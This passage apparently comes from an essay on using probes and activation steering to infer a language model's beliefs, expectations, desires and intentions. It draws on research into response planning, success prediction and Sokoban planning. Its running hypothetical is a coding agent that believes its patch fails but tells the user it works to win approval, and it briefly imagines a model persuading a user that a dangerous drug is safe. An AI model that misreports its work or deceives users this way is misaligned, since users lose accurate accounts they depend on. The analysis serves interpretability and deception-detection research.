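The simplest rule is to use the probe every time. This requires no assumptions about the agent's desires, and for the patch it implies that the agent wants approval. But the rule gives the same answer whether or not the agent uses what the probe reads. If the probe reads "it fails" because of an earlier error that doesn't influence the agent's choices, we would be accusing the agent of deceiving the user based on information it never acted on.

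We could instead always use the belief that best fits the agent's actions. On this rule, the agent thinks the patch might fail and wants to limit the damage. But we had to assume how much it valued the old code to infer its credence, so we can't then use that credence to discover how much it valued the code. The rule also treats every mistake as a sign of what the agent believes. A model that picks A because it favours that letter would count as believing that A leads to a better outcome. Telling the user that the patch works is also an action. If we assume that the agent wants to inform the user, the belief that best fits this action is the stated one, that the patch works.

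A better rule is to use whichever belief caused the action we want to explain. To test whether a belief did, we could steer the agent's internal representation of "this patch fails" towards false while it decides whether to keep a backup. If it no longer keeps a backup for this patch but still keeps them for other risky changes, we have some evidence that the belief guided its choice and that the edit didn't just disrupt the agent.

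The statement is harder to test this way. An agent that says "the patch works" to win approval would say so whatever it believed, so steering would not change the statement. Steering would also not change it if it came from a different representation. To tell these cases apart, we could first tell the agent that the user rewards honest reports of failure. If the agent then admits that the patch fails, and steering makes it say again that the patch works, the representation we are steering can control what it tells the user. In that case, the agent's original statement contradicted a belief it could report, and a desire for approval becomes a good explanation.

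This rule is hard to apply, and current methods may not be good enough. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave them little control over the model's moves. Transplanting part of its written reasoning from another decision was much more effective, and made the model choose the move that fitted the transplanted text. For a model that reasons in writing, the cause of a choice may therefore be easier to find in the text than with a probe. In their experiments, the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, long before it announced the choice. We should therefore read the agent's belief about the patch before it settles on keeping a backup, not when it writes its report.

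Under the rule, the statement and the backup may also have different causes. The belief-relative account assumes that an agent has a single set of beliefs, so we couldn't interpret each action using a different belief and then combine the resulting desires. We might attribute a desire on the basis of the backup alone, or decide that the agent is too divided for the account to apply.

That last option suggests a more cautious rule, which is to attribute no desire when the sources disagree. This seems too strict, though it has some support from philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and Lewis treated coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. But a person who says the ice is safe and then keeps to the edge of the pond still has beliefs and desires. More importantly, a liar says something they don't believe, so under this rule we could never conclude that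 an agent had lied to win approval. It is more reasonable to hold back when we can't find any belief that guides the agent's choices, or when the ones we find keep changing for no good reason.

When we can't run the steering experiments, we can look for conclusions that hold whichever belief is correct. The stated belief implies that the agent values being able to restore the old code at 50 or more, and the probed belief implies a value of at least 1.05. So if the agent isn't making the backup just out of routine, it values being able to restore the old code at least slightly more than skipping the backup. The conclusion that the agent wants approval, however, depends on the probe being right.

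## Probing what a model expects its own outputs to achieve

If the coding agent thinks its patch fails but says that it works, a desire for approval explains this only if the agent expects good news to please the user. Decision theorists make the point precise with expected value. For each output the agent could produce, we multiply the probability of each outcome by the value the agent places on it, and add up the results:

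EV(output) = Σ P(outcome, if the agent produced this output) × V(outcome)

The values are the agent's desires, and the probabilities are its means-end expectations. Two agents can have the same beliefs about the patch and still have different means-end expectations. Suppose each has a credence of 0.95 that the patch fails and expects the user to believe its report. Each values the user's approval at 2 and the user's ending up with a true belief about the patch at 1. But agent A thinks this user likes good news, while agent B thinks the user likes candour. The numbers here are invented:

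| | A says "it works" | A says "it fails" | B says "it works" | B says "it fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the user is correctly informed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 2.55 |

Agent A says that the patch works and agent B admits that it fails. If we had only a truth probe, we would probably decide that A wants approval and B wants to be honest, when they want exactly the same things. If we could also read their expectations, we could infer their desires from their reports. A expects that saying "it works" will raise the chance of approval by 0.6 and lower the chance of informing the user by 0.9, so saying it makes sense only if A values approval more than 1.5 times as much as informing the user.

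We could apply a truth probe to the sentence "If I say that the patch works, the user will be pleased". That might show how the model assesses the sentence when it reads it, but the model may not assess it when deciding what to write. Researchers have therefore tried to use activations from just before a model responds or acts to predict which words it will produce, whether its answer will be right, and what its actions will do to its surroundings.

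### Which words the model will produce

A model's activations can carry information about words that it won't write until much later. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, gave prompts to eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded their activations before they had written anything. They then let the models respond and trained small probes to predict six features of the whole response:

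- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

The probes did better than chance on all six, even on prompts from datasets they had not been trained on. They also predicted the length of a response much better than the models did when asked to estimate the length of their own answers. Estimates from models without post-training had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better.

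Some of these features are easy to guess from the prompt. A request for an essay gets a longer response than a request for a date, so a probe could predict length by detecting the kind of request. One could check this by training a second probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If that probe predicted the first model's responses equally well, neither probe would be good evidence of a plan. Predicting the choice of animal is better evidence, because the opening of a story often doesn't determine it. But Dong and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the response, and they leave open whether the models use this information.

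Researchers at Anthropic did run such a test in 2025, in the rhyming experiment on Claude. Iwan Williams describes it in his AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, *Iwan Williams*. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active beforehand, and it influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, Claude ended the line with a different rhyme, such as "habit".

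Plans for code can be more abstract. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B with 253 lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads that seemed to carry the next task and summed their outputs into a single vector. They then inserted this vector into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was being performed, rather than training a probe to classify the vector. The separate run had no other information about the program.

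Its descriptions matched the model's subsequent code about 60% of the time when the vector came from the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the new code began. When the researchers inserted the vector from the indentation into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time. That required different tokens, so the vector carried something closer to "check for palindromes" than to a particular string of code.

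Before the coding agent writes its report, a method like this might reveal that it is about to report success. We would then know which of the formula's outputs the agent is going to choose, but not what it expects to happen afterwards.

### Whether the answer will succeed

The correctness of an answer is closer to an outcome. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with linear probes, without changing the models. The researchers recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They used models from three families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other tests of knowledge, and they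 predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did.

This is harder when a model reasons before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting and tried to predict from its initial activations whether the majority answer in five attempts would be right. A linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64, and a more complex one reached 0.76. The model may represent its chances in a way that a linear probe can't read. But some causes of failure, such as a slip halfway through, may not be predictable from its initial activations at all.

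If a success probe works, we can use it to infer something about a model's desires. Suppose the probe shows that a model gives itself a 0.6 chance of answering correctly, and the model can also reply "I don't know". Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the model, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −x. The expected value of answering is then 0.6 − 0.4x, which is positive only if x is less than 1.5. So if the model acts on the probed credence and chooses to answer, it must dislike being wrong less than 1.5 times as much as it likes being right.

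The probe may be detecting that a question is hard instead of what the model expects of itself, because the labels record whether the model's answers were correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also finds that probes can predict how difficult people find a question, so the model's internals do contain information about difficulty. Researchers could look at questions that people find easy and the model gets wrong, or the reverse, to see which of the two a probe follows.

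Correctness is also our standard of success, and the model's may be different. If a model wants to persuade a user that a dangerous drug is safe, its answer succeeds when the user believes it. A probe for correct answers would give a low reading on that answer even if the model expected the user to believe it.

### What an action will do to its surroundings

The most detailed evidence about expected effects comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, not from a language model. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards and had no separate component for predicting what its moves would do.

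For each square of the grid, they trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The second prediction concerns an effect on the board as well as the player's own behaviour. The probes did far better than similar ones trained directly on the layout of the board, so much of the computation needed for the predictions took place in the network rather than in the probes.

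The readings also changed as if the network were still working out a plan. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, the probes became better at predicting its later actions. In some games, the readings first showed an obvious but blocked route for a box, and then a longer route that worked.

To test whether the network used these representations, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added a direction from the probes to its activations, to represent that it would never use the squares on the short route, and another to represent the first step of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route:

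| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues conclude that the network plans, and these results are good evidence that the representations guide its moves. It is less clear that the representations are beliefs about effects. If we convinced Ben that a box was about to slide to the right, he would have no reason to push it that way. The network instead pushed the box along the route that the researchers had written into its activations, which suggests that they had changed what it was trying to do. But they had also marked the short route as one that no box would take. Perhaps the network now treated that route as unusable and chose the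 long one because it still wanted the box on the target.

We can also infer expected effects more indirectly, from a model's internal map of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move around a grid and used probes to recover rough maps from it, including where it and its goal were. Its moves were broadly consistent with these maps, and mistakes in the maps could explain many of its apparent failures. Given such a map and the rules of the grid, we can work out where each move would lead, but we have to assume that the model works this out too. That assumption isn't always safe, since the model that Okcu and colleagues studied sometimes reported a wall correctly and then walked into it.

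### What the output will do to a reader

A chatbot's most important effects are usually on what people think, and none of these experiments measures what a model expects a reader to think or do. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) approaches the question through behaviour, using a definition of intention from Ward and colleagues. Roughly, a system intended to cause an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is already guaranteed. For example, if a user reports a heart attack, a model may tell them to call an ambulance. If the model gives different advice when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, then by this test it intended to get them to call one.

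We could test the coding agent by telling it that the user has already submitted a rating and can't change it. If the agent then stops saying that the patch works, we have some evidence both that it wanted a good rating and that it expected good news to help it get one. If it keeps saying that the patch works, we won't know whether it doesn't care about ratings or cares but has never connected them with what it reports.

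A probe for the expected rating could tell these cases apart. To train one, researchers could show a model many replies and label each with the rating that a user gave it. They couldn't simply use ordinary records of conversations, because agents presumably report success more often when their code works. Users would then be pleased after such reports largely because the code ran, and the probe might learn to detect working code. The researchers would have to assign replies at random, so that some users received good news about bad patches and some received bad news about good ones. (They would need the users' agreement, and would have to correct the false reports afterwards.)

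Even then, the labels would record how users actually reacted, not how the model expected them to react. Truth labels cause the same problem when probing for beliefs, and researchers could reduce it here in the same way, by starting with users whose reactions are easy to predict.

### A forecast of one's own output may be an intention

Ben can expect to leave his umbrella on the train because he always does, even though he doesn't intend to. He can also expect to take it to work because he intends to, and this expectation depends on what he wants. If a probe for a model's expectations detects expectations of the second kind, we will unknowingly treat states that depend on the model's desires as if they were purely beliefs.

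Suppose a probe gives a 0.87 chance that the user will approve, just before agent A writes its report. The agent might be 95% likely to say "it works", with a 0.9 chance of approval if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

The agent might instead think the chance of approval is 0.87 whatever it says. The probe would give the same reading, but in this case the agent can't be saying the patch works as a way to win approval. To use the expected-value formula, we need a separate probability of approval for each possible report. The single figure of 0.87 combines those probabilities with the agent's own choice of report, which is what we were trying to explain.

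Williams has examined whether language models have states like intentions by looking for five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions have a directive function, which means that, like desires, they serve to change the world to fit their content. They can concern the distant future, and they can be abstract, like an intention to find a well-paid job. They involve commitment, because someone who intends to do something has decided to do it and tends not to reconsider. They also play a part in planning, since someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to intend to buy tickets at some point.

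Williams applies these tests to the kind of representation that Anthropic found for "rabbit" and to function vectors. Eric Todd and colleagues discovered function vectors by giving models a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and extracting a vector that seemed to represent the task. When they inserted this vector while a model read the single word "common", the model answered "rare". Williams and Bayne had already noted in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that function vectors appear to direct a model's behaviour and not merely describe the text.

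Both kinds of representation can be fairly abstract and can concern words some way ahead, and the rhyming experiment provides good evidence of planning. It is less clear that their function is to direct the model's behaviour. While a model is still reading a list of opposites, the vector may only describe the list, and it may start to direct behaviour once the model begins to write. How a representation arose may also matter. During pre-training, a model predicts text that people wrote, so a representation of "rabbit" would have helped it to predict someone else's rhyme. If a representation's function has to come from a history of selection, perhaps only models later rewarded for the text they produced have representations whose function is to direct.

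This makes it particularly hard to separate belief from intention in a language model. The same computation can predict how an author will continue a text and determine how the model itself will continue it. When the coding agent's activations represent "the patch works" as the next sentence, that representation may have begun as a prediction of what a typical programmer would write.

Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that the resemblance to human intentions is weakest in commitment, partly because chance affects which rhyme Claude finally writes. Friedman and Duede's comparison with people who keep a second plan available does not explain how an agent could intend to write "rabbit" if another run might produce "habit".

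Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model seems to reconstruct its current goal repeatedly from the prompt, whereas we usually think of a person as holding on to an intention once formed. Halfway through a piece of code, they replaced what a broader set of 250 heads could read from the list of tasks with the entries from another prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time. They argue that this still counts as having a goal under theories where what matters is what a system represents, not how it maintains the representation.

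### Expectations about replies the model will not give

One way to test whether an agent intends an output or merely forecasts it is to put an obstacle in front of that output. Suppose we start the agent's report with "Unfortunately". If it merely predicted that it would write "the patch works", it should now predict whatever seems likely after that word. If it intends to convince the user that the patch works, it should still try to convey that message, perhaps by writing "Unfortunately, this took a while, but the patch works". Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied do not reliably overcome obstacles like this in what they write next. This counts somewhat against treating the plans the researchers found as full intentions, though a person may also give up a plan when something interrupts it.

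A better test for our purposes would measure expectations about several replies, including ones that the model would never choose. Researchers could write out each possible report, have the model process it as a draft, and read a probe for whether the user would approve. They could then repeat this after changing the model's goal, as in the two-instruction test for belief. If agent A follows instructions, we might get these readings (the numbers are again invented):

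| Reading | Told to please the user | Told to annoy the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, if the draft says "it works" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Approval, if the draft says "it fails" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that it will say "it works" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Approval, before it has a draft | 0.87 | 0.33 |

The agent's goal doesn't affect how it thinks this user would react to each report, so the first two readings should stay the same. The other two should change because they depend on which report the agent will choose. If the readings for the drafts also changed, the probe would probably be detecting whether a draft suited the agent's purpose, which is much closer to a desire than to a belief.

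Researchers could then check that the agent uses these expectations. They could steer its activations to lower the approval it expects from saying "it works", without changing what it thinks about the patch. The agent should then become less likely to say this if it wants approval, and more likely to if it has been told to annoy the user. This would be rationalising use of a means-end expectation, tested under two different goals.

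Drafts that the model would not write may change the expectations that researchers want to probe. If its half-finished report contains a cheerful lie, the model may continue as a character who tells such lies, and its expectations may change accordingly. To reduce this risk, researchers could present the drafts as someone else's suggestions, but the model may then assess how a user would react to a colleague's report rather than its own.

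The agent may also have no expectations about most of the replies it could give. Training that rewards pleasing reports might make a model say "it works" without the model ever representing that this would please anyone. Such a model would not want approval, however reliably it won it, on the version of the belief-relative account that requires means-end expectations, though it still might on Stalnaker's version. But models trained on rewards may learn more than habits of this kind. The Sokoban network learned to represent where its boxes would go, although nobody had designed it to predict anything.
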